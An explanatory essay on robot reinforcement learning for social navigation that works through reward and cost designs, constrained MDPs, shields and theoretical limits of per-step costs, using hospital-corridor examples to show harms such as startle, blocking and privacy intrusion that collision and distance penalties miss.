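# Harms to people that collision and distance costs miss in robot reinforcement learning

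## What collision and distance costs measure

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher later. In a field called social navigation, roboticists use it to teach wheeled robots to cross crowded hospitals, airports and pavements. To keep people safe, engineers almost always lower the score when the robot hits someone or comes too close.

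Collision and distance penalties deal with bodily injury rather well. But a robot can also startle the people around it, make them uneasy, stand in their way, record them, override their requests, or treat a child or a wheelchair user worse than everyone else. Whether training discourages any of this depends on what the score includes.

### Learning from a score

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, a survey of the field, describe it by five ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to another, a reward, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. At each time step the robot observes the state, picks an action, lands in a new state and receives a reward r. The policy, written π, is the rule that picks the actions,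 and in current work it is a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

In model-free reinforcement learning, the robot learns this policy without building any model that predicts how the world, or the people in it, will respond. Q-learning is the textbook case. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and after every step it nudges the estimate towards what has just happened:

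$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\big)$$

Here s′ is the next state, b ranges over the actions available in it, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the update. Most of the recent systems discussed below instead use proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy network directly but learns from the same data. What the robot does to a bystander can affect the update only through r and s′. If she flinches but neither the reward nor the recorded next state changes, the robot learns nothing from it.

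### People as moving parts

Collision and distance costs use little information about each person. *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) divides each moving agent's state into two parts. Other agents can observe its position, velocity and radius, which take five numbers to describe, but not its goal, preferred speed or heading. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to human crowds and keeps the same observable description, so the robot observes each person as a moving disc.

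More recent systems sense people better but describe them much as earlier systems did. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot knows exactly where everyone is. Instead, a perception network uses raw laser scans to estimate positions and velocities, each with a measure of uncertainty, and gives a confidence that each detected object is a person.

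In the 2018 experiments, each simulated pedestrian starts on a circle four metres in radius and heads for the opposite side, steered by a standard avoidance rule. The destination is there to make the pedestrian move, and no term in the reward depends on whether the pedestrian arrives or how late.

Simulated people often cannot react to the robot. Van Der Meer and colleagues hide the robot from them during training so that the policy takes full responsibility for avoiding them, as do Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *KinematicRL*. This is sensible for preventing collisions, since a robot that relies on people to move out of the way is dangerous. But because nobody in the simulation ever slows down, steps back or freezes in response to the robot, a model-free learner, which has only this experience to learn from, cannot learn that real people do.

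### One current reward, worked through

The reward that Van Der Meer and colleagues published in October 2026 is a good specimen. Its main part reads as follows, with d for the gap in metres between the edge of the robot and the nearest person:

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.5 & \text{if the robot hits a person } (d \le 0)\\ -0.05 & \text{if it hits an obstacle}\\ -\dfrac{(0.2 - d)\times 0.25}{2} & \text{if } 0 < d < 0.2\\ +1 & \text{if it reaches the goal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

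The 0.25 is the time step in seconds. Two small extra terms reward progress towards the goal (weight 0.03) and penalise fast turning (weight 0.0075).

A robot 0.1 m from someone receives a penalty of (0.2 − 0.1) × 0.25 / 2 = 0.0125 for each quarter-second step. At 0.3 m the penalty is zero at any speed. Ignoring the discount, one collision carries the same penalty as 40 steps, or ten seconds, spent 0.1 m from a person, and the reward for reaching the goal offsets twenty seconds at that distance.

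The distance penalty at each step does not depend on speed, so a robot inside the 0.2 m zone receives a smaller total penalty if it passes a person faster. Suppose it travels one metre alongside someone at a gap of 0.1 m. This takes eight steps at half a metre per second, for a total penalty of 0.1, but only four steps at one metre per second, for a total of 0.05. Most people would presumably like the faster pass less.

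This form of reward dates from 2016, when Chen and colleagues wrote it for agents avoiding one another. They set the penalty for a collision at 0.25, the distance threshold at 0.2 m and the reward for arriving at 1. Their derivation doesn't draw on how people feel about a gap of 0.2 m. Early in training, two agents passed each other with more than 0.4 m to spare, which Chen and colleagues called "too much slack" because the reward implied a gap of about 0.2 m. Any distance beyond the threshold wastes time, so training tends to remove it.

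Later papers often reuse this structure. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 2018 reward with its numbers unchanged. Xu and colleagues keep the collision penalty of 0.25 and add a penalty of 0.01 for each ordinary step to discourage dawdling. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses larger numbers (a penalty of 20 for a collision and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal) and a distance threshold of 0.25 m, but its distance penalty also grows linearly as the gap closes.

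Some designers have gone beyond the usual distance penalty. *SocNavGym* (2023), which introduces a simulator for this kind of training, describes that penalty as "agnostic to the context of the social situation". *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) replaces the single threshold with a continuous field of discomfort around each person, based on proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) adds a term for yielding when a pedestrian crosses the robot's path. It also multiplies the closeness penalty by (1 + v/v_max), where v is the robot's speed, so the penalty for a step at top speed is twice what it would be at a standstill. This speed factor is an improvement, but a smaller one than it looks, because passing faster still lowers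 the total penalty. For a pass of fixed length and gap, going from half speed to full speed raises the factor from 1.5 to 2 but halves the number of steps, so the total falls by a third.

### The same distance as a limit or a filter

A penalty inside the reward has a price, and a robot in enough of a hurry will pay it. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is meant to prevent this trade. It keeps a separate cost signal c, a number that counts harm or danger at each step, and puts a ceiling d on its expected total (this d is a budget, and has nothing to do with the distance above). Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, state the problem in its usual form:

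$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The goal is to find the policy with the most reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) formulates robot navigation among pedestrians this way, with a reward and a cost after every action.

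Keeping cost separate from reward helps policies stay within a cost limit. Tomilin and colleagues compared an algorithm that subtracts costs from the reward with one that raises or lowers the weight on cost during training, depending on whether the policy is within the limit. Over eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, the first stayed within the limit 50% of the time and the second 96%, although the second earned little reward on the harder levels. However, the limit applies only to average cost. In CRAX, a policy counts as safe if its cost per episode, averaged over 128 episodes, is below 25. If the cost is one point for each step above a speed limit, a robot that speeds for 24 steps in every episode still counts as safe.

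A shield works differently. It is a filter between the policy and the motors that blocks or replaces any action which would break a stated safety rule. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a function ∇ that assigns to each state s the set ∇(s) of permitted actions. The shielded policy then obeys

$$\pi_\nabla(s) = \pi(s) \;\text{ if }\; \pi(s) \in \nabla(s), \qquad \text{otherwise some other action in } \nabla(s)$$

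The substitute action might be a safe default, such as braking, or the permitted action closest to the one the policy chose; *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists both. The safety guarantee is only as good as the model of the world it relies on. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes decisions as safe "within the assumed model".

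Van Der Meer and colleagues use a mechanism similar to a shield. At each step, it uses the latest laser scan to limit the available speeds so that the robot's next position cannot overlap any measured point. In tests of a simple network, the share of episodes ending in a collision with an obstacle was 12.6% without the mechanism and 1.5% with it, though the version with it also encoded its actions differently.

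### Four events in a hospital corridor

A hypothetical delivery robot carries medicines along a hospital corridor 2 m wide. The robot is 0.5 m across and learned to drive from the October 2026 reward. A person in the simulator is 0.6 m across. The robot can easily pass someone at a gap of 0.3 m, because the robot, the person and the gap take up 1.4 m, which leaves 0.6 m between them and the walls.

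On its first trip, the robot comes up behind a patient walking slowly with a drip stand. She does not hear it, and it overtakes her at full speed, 0.3 m away. The distance penalty applies only to gaps below 0.2 m, so it is zero. It would also be zero if the robot had passed her slowly or from the front at the same distance.

Later the robot stops across the doorway of a ward, and a man who wants to leave waits a metre away inside. The robot incurs no cost for blocking him. A reward like that of Xu and colleagues would penalise the robot's lost time by 0.01 per step, but the penalty would be the same if it had stopped against an empty stretch of wall.

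The robot's camera films a patient being washed three metres away, through another open door. This harm is missing from the whole formulation, not only from the reward. The policy controls only the robot's forward speed and turning speed. It has no action that starts or stops recording, so no reward could teach it to stop.

Finally, a patient in a chair tells the robot to go away. The policy's inputs are laser scans, the position of the goal, and a few facts about the robot's own body, so it receives no speech. The robot stays 0.3 m from the chair and incurs no cost.

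When two behaviours carry the same penalty, training favours the one that reaches the goal sooner, because discounting reduces the value of later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, arriving ten steps earlier makes the goal reward worth about a tenth more. Overtaking slowly and waiting beside the doorway instead of blocking it both take time, and nothing in the reward offsets the delay, so training discourages them.

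Moving the distance penalty into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) does not rule out any of the four events. Each has zero cost at every step, so each is allowed under any budget, even a budget of zero. A shield that forbids overlap, or gaps under 0.2 m, also permits all four. Both methods make the robot follow the cost signal more strictly, but neither accounts for harms the signal omits. Adding cost terms for those harms works only if a number per step can express them.

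### How standard these signals are

Kabir and Mysorewala compared more than 100 works on social navigation with deep reinforcement learning, published from 2017 to 2025, and report that all of them include a collision penalty, a penalty for coming uncomfortably close to people and a reward for arriving. Some papers add other terms, such as penalties for moving against the flow of pedestrians, cutting through a space where people are interacting or breaking up a group.

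What researchers measure afterwards is just as lopsided. The survey gives these shares for the metrics that the works report:

| Metric | Share of works |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% |
| Collision rate | 57% |
| Navigation time | 34% |
| Separation distance | 30% |
| Comfort or intrusion | 27% |
| Timeout rate | 11.7% |
| Path length | 9% |
| Social naturalness | 1.9% |
| Smoothness of velocity | 1.9% |

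The 27% for comfort largely reflects measures of distance, because the survey's comfort metrics record how often, or how closely, the robot approaches other agents. Zhou and colleagues likewise count a case of discomfort whenever the robot comes within 0.5 m of a person without touching them. Xu and colleagues call interpersonal distance a "practical geometric surrogate for human comfort". Experiments with people are needed to test how well distance tracks their own ratings of comfort. Yielding, queuing and etiquette in lifts appear as metrics only once or twice in the survey.

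General research on safe reinforcement learning is further still from the corridor. CRAX has five types of cost:

- hazard: touching a solid obstacle or entering a danger zone
- velocity: exceeding a speed limit
- height: rising above a set level
- contact: letting a restricted limb touch the ground
- boundary: leaving the permitted area

Readers who work on robots among people could misread "Contact", which concerns a simulated walker that has to keep certain feet in the air. None of the eight tasks involves a person. The velocity cost comes closest to addressing the case of the patient with the drip stand, but its limit is a fraction of the speed the same body reaches without constraints, so in the hospital it would slow the robot as much in an empty corridor at night as behind her. CRAX exists to compare algorithms quickly, so these limits are not faults, but a method can top the benchmark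 without anyone having learned how it behaves around people.

### What the two signals do well

One good reason collision and distance costs are so widely used is that a simulator can calculate them at every step with almost no extra computation, since the gap between two discs follows from simple geometry. Tomilin and colleagues train each policy for 500 million steps, at peak rates of around a million steps per second on two of their tasks, and human judges could not score a meaningful fraction of those steps.

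Collision and distance costs are also objective. Two laboratories that measure the same encounter will get the same distance, though the people involved may well disagree about how it felt. A robot can also check the distance before it moves, as a shield requires.

Collision and distance costs mainly measure the risk of injury. A robot that never touches anyone cannot crush a foot or knock over a frail patient by driving into them. By this standard, the training succeeds. In simulated tests with up to ten people, the three versions of the system by Van Der Meer and colleagues hit a person in 0.0% to 0.3% of episodes and spent roughly 88% to 90% of their paths more than half a metre from everyone. Zhou and colleagues put safety ahead of every other objective because even rare collisions accumulate over long operation. At a collision rate of 0.3% per trip, a hospital robot that makes 100 trips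 a day would hit someone about twice a week.

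## What a harm needs before it can be written as a cost

The obvious remedy for the four events in the hospital corridor is to add a cost term for each. But a cost term has a particular form: a number c(s, a) that depends on the current state s and action a, and that the training software adds to the numbers from other steps. Some harms fit that form easily and some do not fit it at all. Four questions help to sort them:

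1. Can a sensor or a simulator read the harm during training?
2. Does the harm depend only on the present state and action, or also on what happened before?
3. Does it make sense to add the harm up, over time and across people?
4. Does the harm depend on what the person wanted, or on what they would otherwise have done?

Whether a sensor can detect a harm is a practical question. The other questions are partly mathematical, and researchers have proved several theorems about what can be expressed by assigning a number to each step. Most of these theorems are about rewards, but they also apply to any single cost total, because a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

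### What the training software can read

During training in a simulator, the cost calculation can use facts that the robot will never have. The 2018 simulator, for example, stored each pedestrian's destination, so a designer could have added a cost for delaying pedestrians. After training, the robot needs only the policy, unless it also has a shield. The shield must work from the robot's own sensors.

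However, a simulator contains only what somebody has put into it, so if its simulated people ignore the robot, a penalty for making them flinch is always zero. In training on a real robot, the penalty depends on what the sensors can detect. A laser scanner, for example, measures distances, which a blink does not change.

### What a number per step can express

A reward or cost is Markov if it depends only on the present step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three definitions of a task, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). It proves that under each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

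One of their examples has the structure of "one or the other, but not both". In hospital terms, suppose a cleaning robot moves back and forth between two bays forever. In each bay it either vacuums, which is loud (L), or passes through quietly (Q). The nurses want it to vacuum exactly one bay, and they don't mind which. Vacuuming both is too noisy, and vacuuming neither leaves the ward dirty. Let V with two letters stand for the total reward of a policy, so that LQ is loud in the first bay and quiet in the second. The robot visits the bays in the same order whatever it does, so each total is a part earned in the first bay plus a part earned in the second. It follows that

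$$V_{LQ} + V_{QL} = V_{LL} + V_{QQ}$$

If both acceptable policies, LQ and QL, reach the highest possible total M, the left side is 2M. The right side must then also be 2M, and since neither LL nor QQ can exceed M, both equal M. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the two unacceptable ones optimal too. Even if the acceptable policies don't have to be optimal, no reward can give each of them a higher total than each unacceptable one, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

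Abel and colleagues prove the theorem for environments with finitely many states and actions, deterministic policies and deterministic rewards. They treat the discount factor as part of the environment, judge a reward by the totals it gives from the starting state, and ignore whether it makes learning easier. Under these assumptions, tasks that no reward can express are common. For each experimental setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or determines that none exists.

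Having the nurses pick a bay would work in principle. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. They add that training on a complex problem rarely reaches the optimum, so a useful reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the same puzzle with two separate limits. If the robot earns one point each time it vacuums, discounted by 0.9 per step, the totals are 0 for QQ, about 4.7 for QL, about 5.3 for LQ and 10 for LL. Requiring a total of at least 2 and at most 8 therefore admits only QL and LQ, the two acceptable policies. Miura proves that enough such limits can always separate acceptable deterministic policies from unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable and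 an unacceptable policy visit the same states and actions equally often. This is an argument for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), but the guarantee may require as many limits as there are unacceptable policies. A robot with three actions in each of 20 states has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies.

Many harms to people depend on the past. A second close pass within a minute probably bothers someone more than the first, but a state that holds only positions and velocities can be the same both times, and so can the cost. The usual fix is state augmentation, which stores the relevant part of the past in the state. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) gives a small example of the problem, in which a robot has to reach two kinds of place. No policy based only on the current state and the time can guarantee both, because it cannot take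 into account whether the robot has already been to one of them, which a single stored bit would record.

A reward machine organises this kind of memory into a few states, with rules for moving between them and a reward function for each move. To penalise repeated close passes more heavily, it could have separate states for none, one, two, and three or more. But with one such counter for each of 20 patients, the memory has 4²⁰ possible states, or about a trillion. A neural network doesn't have to train on all of them, but it needs enough to generalise. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including reward machines, and argues that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

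A robot can also fail in some duties without any single action being the violation. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, imagines a delivery robot on a narrow bridge. It must not push people into the river, and a shield can enforce that one action at a time. Rescuing someone who has fallen in takes a sequence of actions, so Dargasz treats the rescue as a separate task with its own training. Moving out of a doorway so that someone can leave is more like the rescue, because it can also take several actions.

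### Adding harm up

When each event adds a fixed cost, the total cost rises in proportion to the number of events, but the harm may not. Suppose one policy wakes a patient five times every night, while another wakes her nine times on half the nights and never on the rest. At a cost of one per waking, the second policy has the lower average cost, 4.5 per night compared with 5. But if the harm of a night equals the square of the number of wakings, the second policy is more harmful, with an expected harm of 40.5 per night compared with 25.

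No Markov cost can add up to the square of the count in every environment. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their totals can differ only by a fixed scale and a fixed shift. Their proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which is true of nearly all practical systems. They note an exception for environments where the whole history can be read from the state, which is why memory helps. If the state records how often the robot has woken her tonight, the cost can be 1 for the first waking, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and so on. Ignoring the discount, the total cost of five wakings is then 25.

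Adding across people raises a different problem. Suppose three policies cause two patients discomfort of (5, 5), (1, 8) and (8, 1), and the ward judges a policy by the patient who fares worst. It then ranks (5, 5) above the other two. A single cost with weights w₁ and w₂ for the patients would have to satisfy

$$5w_1 + 5w_2 < w_1 + 8w_2 \quad \text{and} \quad 5w_1 + 5w_2 < 8w_1 + w_2$$

Adding the two inequalities gives 10(w₁ + w₂) < 9(w₁ + w₂), which is impossible unless the weights reward discomfort. Tossing a coin each day to choose between the two lopsided policies would lower each patient's average discomfort to 4.5, but one patient or the other would still suffer an 8 every day.

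Skalse and Abate prove in general that one Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking follows a fixed weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express protecting the worst-off, ranking harms in strict order of importance, or maximising the total of one reward while the total of another meets a threshold. A CMDP does the last of these, so its separate limit can express a requirement that no weight inside the reward can. Group constraints, which set a separate limit for each group of people, rely on the same fact.

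Addition also becomes awkward when people discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, mentions a household robot that serves a couple, but works through a simpler case. An agent can play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing once and then working forever has a total value of 3.20, against 3.00 for always working and 1.00 for always playing. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day the totals are the same, so it plays again, and it ends up always playing, which has the lowest value of the three.

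Pitis proved that, under standard axioms of rational choice, no Markov way of combining the objectives avoids this problem in general when their discount factors differ. The problem doesn't arise if the factors are equal. When they differ, the agent can avoid it by storing only one extra number per objective, its current weight. After the first step, the weight on play has shrunk to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. An agent that remembers these weights compares 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for play with 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for work, so it chooses work, as planned.

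### What could have happened, and what the person wanted

A hospital might want its robots always to leave patients a clear way out. A robot can break this rule even if no patient tries to leave. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal because they concern what is possible, not only what occurs. Their own example is an instruction to always be able to return to the start. They write a modal reward as R(s, a, τ), where τ is the transition function, which determines which states can follow which.

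For a task that depends on what is possible, an ordinary reward can rank policies correctly in any one known environment. An engineer with a floor plan could list every position in which the robot seals an exit and attach a cost to each, but the list may be wrong if someone moves a bed. No single ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. This is a serious limitation for model-free learning, whose appeal is that nobody has to supply a model of the environment first. Abel and colleagues found that even for an ordinary task, a Markov reward may exist for each of two buildings without any one reward working in both.

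A cost also can't penalize how a robot would respond to events that never occur in training. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) recounts an example by Abel and colleagues in which two policies differ only in what they do in a state that neither ever reaches. No Markov reward can rank one above the other. So if no simulated child ever steps out from behind a curtain, a robot that would drive into the child scores the same as one that would brake.

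Knowing what a person can physically do is not enough to know what they want. The man inside the ward doorway may want to leave, or he may be waiting for a nurse. If the state contains only his position and velocity, it is the same in both cases, so c(s, a) must be the same too. If 30% of people who stand there want to leave, the fairest single cost for blocking the door is 0.3 of the full harm. That is too high for the people who don't want to leave and far too low for those who do.

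The fix is to add his goal g to the state and use a cost c(s, g, a). A simulator can supply g because the designer chose it. In the real ward, the robot has to estimate g, perhaps from where he looks and how he moves. If the robot assigns probability b to his wanting to leave, the expected cost of blocking him is b times the full cost. The estimate may be wrong, and improving it usually means watching people more closely, which can intrude on their privacy. A cost based on what he would have done without the robot is even harder to estimate, because it compares actual events with events that never took place.

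### Limiting every continuation

Because a CMDP limits only the average, harmless trips can pay for harmful ones: under a limit of 1 per trip, 99 trips with no cost make room for one with a cost of 100. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, replace the single limit with one that applies after every history h the robot might reach:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t}\, c_{t'} \;\Big|\; h\Big] \le \theta(s_t)$$

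At every point, the expected future cost must stay under a limit θ set for the current state. Once the robot reaches a narrow passage near people, low-cost trips that avoided the passage can no longer offset the expected cost from there. This is stricter than a CMDP, but it still constrains only an average over what may happen next. Past harm does not count, so a robot that has just frightened someone has the same limit as one in the same state that has not. Gan and Mandal note that other researchers cap the accumulated cost instead, which requires a running total in the state.

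Under the stricter limit, a policy with memory can get more reward. In a version of Gan and Mandal's example, a robot enters the same corridor from ward 1 or ward 2 with equal probability. A shortcut there brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 for trips that start in ward 1 and 1 for those that start in ward 2. A policy that uses only the present state can never take the shortcut, so its reward is 0, while one that also uses the starting ward can take it on trips from ward 2, for an expected reward of γ/2.

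Gan and Mandal prove that finding a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method exists. If memory is allowed, their algorithm runs in polynomial time and comes as close as desired to the best reward and to meeting the limits. While running, the policy only has to store a target for future reward and one for future cost. However, the algorithm needs a finite list of states and the full transition function. A model-free learner doesn't have the transition function, and in a real corridor it doesn't have such a list either.

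### Learning the cost from comparisons

People who cannot write a formula for a harm may still be able to say which of two runs was worse. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, train a neural network ĉ(s, a) on such judgements. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\big), \qquad \hat C(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat c(s_t, a_t)$$

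Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two runs, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The higher the second run's cost, the more likely people are to prefer the first. Each run is also labeled safe or unsafe, and training pushes the learned total cost to 0 or below for safe runs and above 0 for unsafe ones.

Comparisons between runs reveal the order of their costs better than the amounts. Four runs with true costs of 2, 4, 6 and 100 have the same order as four with costs of 2, 4, 6 and 8, but the averages are 28 and 5. If the limit on the average is 20, the first set fails and the second passes. Li and colleagues argue that real costs often have such long tails, because one collision tends to lead to others, and that the standard model underestimates them. Their remedy, a "dead zone", pushes the learned total cost of an unsafe run towards values above a margin δ instead of just above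 0.

On all six simulated robot tasks, the method's average true cost ended below the limit, while the standard comparison model's did so on only one. In a navigation task with a limit of 20, the method reached a cost of 18.5 and a reward of 23.4, while the standard model reached a cost of 27.0. An algorithm that received the true cost directly did about as well as the method, with a cost of 20.7 and a reward of 23.5. Setting the margin too high made the robot overcautious.

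In the robot tests, software rather than people answered the comparison queries, using the known true cost. Each task took 20,000 queries, which would take a person about 55 hours at ten seconds each. The method also assumes that the answers contain no errors or inconsistencies. The tasks involved speed limits and obstacles, so the results show that the method can recover a cost that already exists as a formula. It is still unclear whether it can recover something like unease, on which two observers may disagree.

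The learned cost is still a sum of per-step numbers, so it has every limitation described above, however many comparisons people provide. Skalse and Abate make the same criticism of reward learning in general, because most methods assume that a Markov reward fits people's preferences.

Demonstrations are an alternative when an expert can show the right behaviour. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) train a network to estimate whether a state resembles those the expert visited. They criticise an earlier approach that multiplies such estimates over a whole run. A run of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be safe, would score only 37%, and a robot trained this way may avoid everything unfamiliar. Their method scores individual steps, so a robot that strays can still gain by returning to safety. Both methods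 treat an unfamiliar state as suspect, even if nobody would mind the robot being there.

### Three ways to miss a harm

A trained robot may still harm people simply because no one has written a cost for that harm. The hospital robot already estimates everyone's position and velocity, so a designer could add a few lines of code that penalize its speed whenever it comes up behind someone within a metre. The penalty might or might not track well how much the robot startles people, but designers can already try it.

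A cost of one per flinch is easy to define, but the robot's sensors do not detect when a person flinches, and its simulator does not produce flinches. Fixing this takes a better sensor, simulated people who react, or human labels. A new learning algorithm alone would not help, because the flinch cost in its training data would always be zero.

A third problem arises when the robot should protect the worse-off of two patients. No fixed weighting of the patients' discomfort would rank the policies correctly, even if the robot could measure that discomfort perfectly, so more sensors would not help. Setting a separate limit on each patient's discomfort might.

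Recorded runs can help distinguish these cases. If people judge two runs differently but the logs are identical, the logs lack some information. If the logs differ but no sum of per-step numbers reproduces the judgements, the cost has the wrong form. If such a sum exists but the training code leaves it out, someone should add it.

A harm can move from one case to another when the state changes. If the state omits the goal of the man in the doorway, no cost can express the harm of blocking him. Once the state includes his goal, the cost is easy to write, and the hard part is finding out what he wants.

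## Startling people

When the delivery robot overtook the patient with the drip stand, neither its sensors nor its simulator could have registered a flinch. A designer can instead run an experiment to measure how often people flinch at a given speed and distance, and use the results to limit the robot's speed. The robot already measures both speed and distance, so it can apply the limit without detecting each flinch.

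### Startle and surprise

Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, describe the startle reflex as a rapid, involuntary defence against a sudden stimulus, which can be a sound, a sight, a touch or a disturbance of balance. The eyes can close within 53 milliseconds. Surprise is an emotion that arises when events do not match what someone expected. It can occur without anything loud or sudden, such as when an expected event fails to happen. A robot that lurches into motion may startle and surprise people, while one that stops halfway through a doorway for no visible reason may only surprise them.

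Startle and surprise are both harms even if the robot touches nobody, because they interrupt whatever the person was doing. In earlier experiments that Sharma and colleagues review, a startling stimulus made people worse at tracking a target for the first two seconds, and they took up to ten seconds to recover. In a visual matching task, the effect lasted up to 31 seconds. Surprise interrupted people for almost a second and slowed their reactions by up to 0.7 seconds. A passing robot probably startles people less than most laboratory stimuli do, but even a short lapse could matter when a nurse is measuring out a dose.

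The robot has to avoid startling people because it can't respond in time to prevent the reaction. The policy trained with the October 2026 reward sets a new speed every 250 milliseconds, so a person can blink or jerk before it sets the next one.

### What makes a robot startling

A robot's speed is the best-documented cause of startle. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025), 56 people sorted objects at a virtual table with a robot arm on the other side. They rated their surprise from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much"). The average rose from 1.19 when the arm moved at 60 degrees per second to 1.65 at 180 degrees per second, though most people were barely surprised even at the fastest speed. Ratings of fear rose almost identically.

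A robot's speed seems to matter more when people cannot easily predict its path. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, Haney, Ammons and Choi (2026) had people load boxes onto a virtual robot on wheels. When person and robot both went straight down an aisle, average surprise was about the same at 0.5 m/s (1.23) and 1.5 m/s (1.28). When the route curved around the end of a shelf, surprise rose from 1.32 to 1.72 with the same increase in speed. The shelf may have hidden the robot, or people may have found a turning robot harder to predict. Both studies report 56 participants with the same average age and work experience, so they probably tested the same people and should not count as independent evidence.

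Toyohashi University of Technology (2026) reports a similar result from Matsubara, Tamura and colleagues, whose participants found a virtual mobile robot's unpredictable movements unpleasant and arousing. That experiment used one robot in a simple space, without corners or other pedestrians.

Closeness also matters, but how much depends on the part of the body. In *SRL Proxemics* (Zhou, Takashita and colleagues, 2026), 18 people wore a pair of robot arms on their backs while a hidden operator steered the arms. Most accepted the arms near their hands and forearms, but 12 ruled out the area around the elbow, which participants often described as prone to flinching. Seventeen wanted the arms to stay about an arm's length from the head. Even near the head, 15 said that predictability and control affected their comfort, and one would accept a close handover because "I'm expecting it and I can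 stop it". People may well feel differently about a robot they are not wearing, but a simulator that represents each person as a disc cannot distinguish an elbow from a forearm, or an approach the person requested from an unexpected one.

### How a flinch leads to injury

A startled person may jerk into the robot. Suppose an arm moves at 0.25 m/s, slowly enough that bumping a resting hand does no damage. If the hand jerks towards it at 1 m/s, the two meet at 1.25 m/s. The energy available in an impact grows with the square of the relative speed, so this collision has 25 times as much as the bump against a resting hand. Haney and colleagues also point out that a sudden human movement can make a collision more likely and raise its force. A speed limit based only on the robot's movement therefore leaves out part of the risk.

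The person may also fall. Wu, Wang and Hu (*Beyond Collision Avoidance*, 2026) compare a robot's sudden approach to a pedestrian stepping abruptly into someone's path, which forces that person to correct their balance quickly. They used sensors to record the motion and muscle activity of 16 healthy adults picking boxes off a shelf. When a participant entered a zone marked in the software as unsafe, a mobile robot drove up to guide them out of it.

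The robot's planner penalised collisions and any distance under 1.2 m, but people still moved differently around it. The average acceleration of the right thigh over a trial was 0.48 m/s² without the robot, 0.57 with a slow robot and 0.63 with a fast one. During the approach, the faster robot also caused greater limb accelerations and brief increases in muscle activity. Some of this was surely people stepping aside, since the robot was there to make them move. The experiment shows that a robot with the usual penalties can disturb how people move, but it did not measure falls, so the claim that such a robot could make a patient fall is still an inference.

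### The Expectable Motion Unit

The most direct attempt to control startle is a speed limiter for robot arms. Kirschner and colleagues (2021) observe in *Expectable Motion Unit* that a robot can meet the usual biomechanical safety standards and still make a person move suddenly and involuntarily. Their method measures how often this happens, then slows the robot enough to make it rare.

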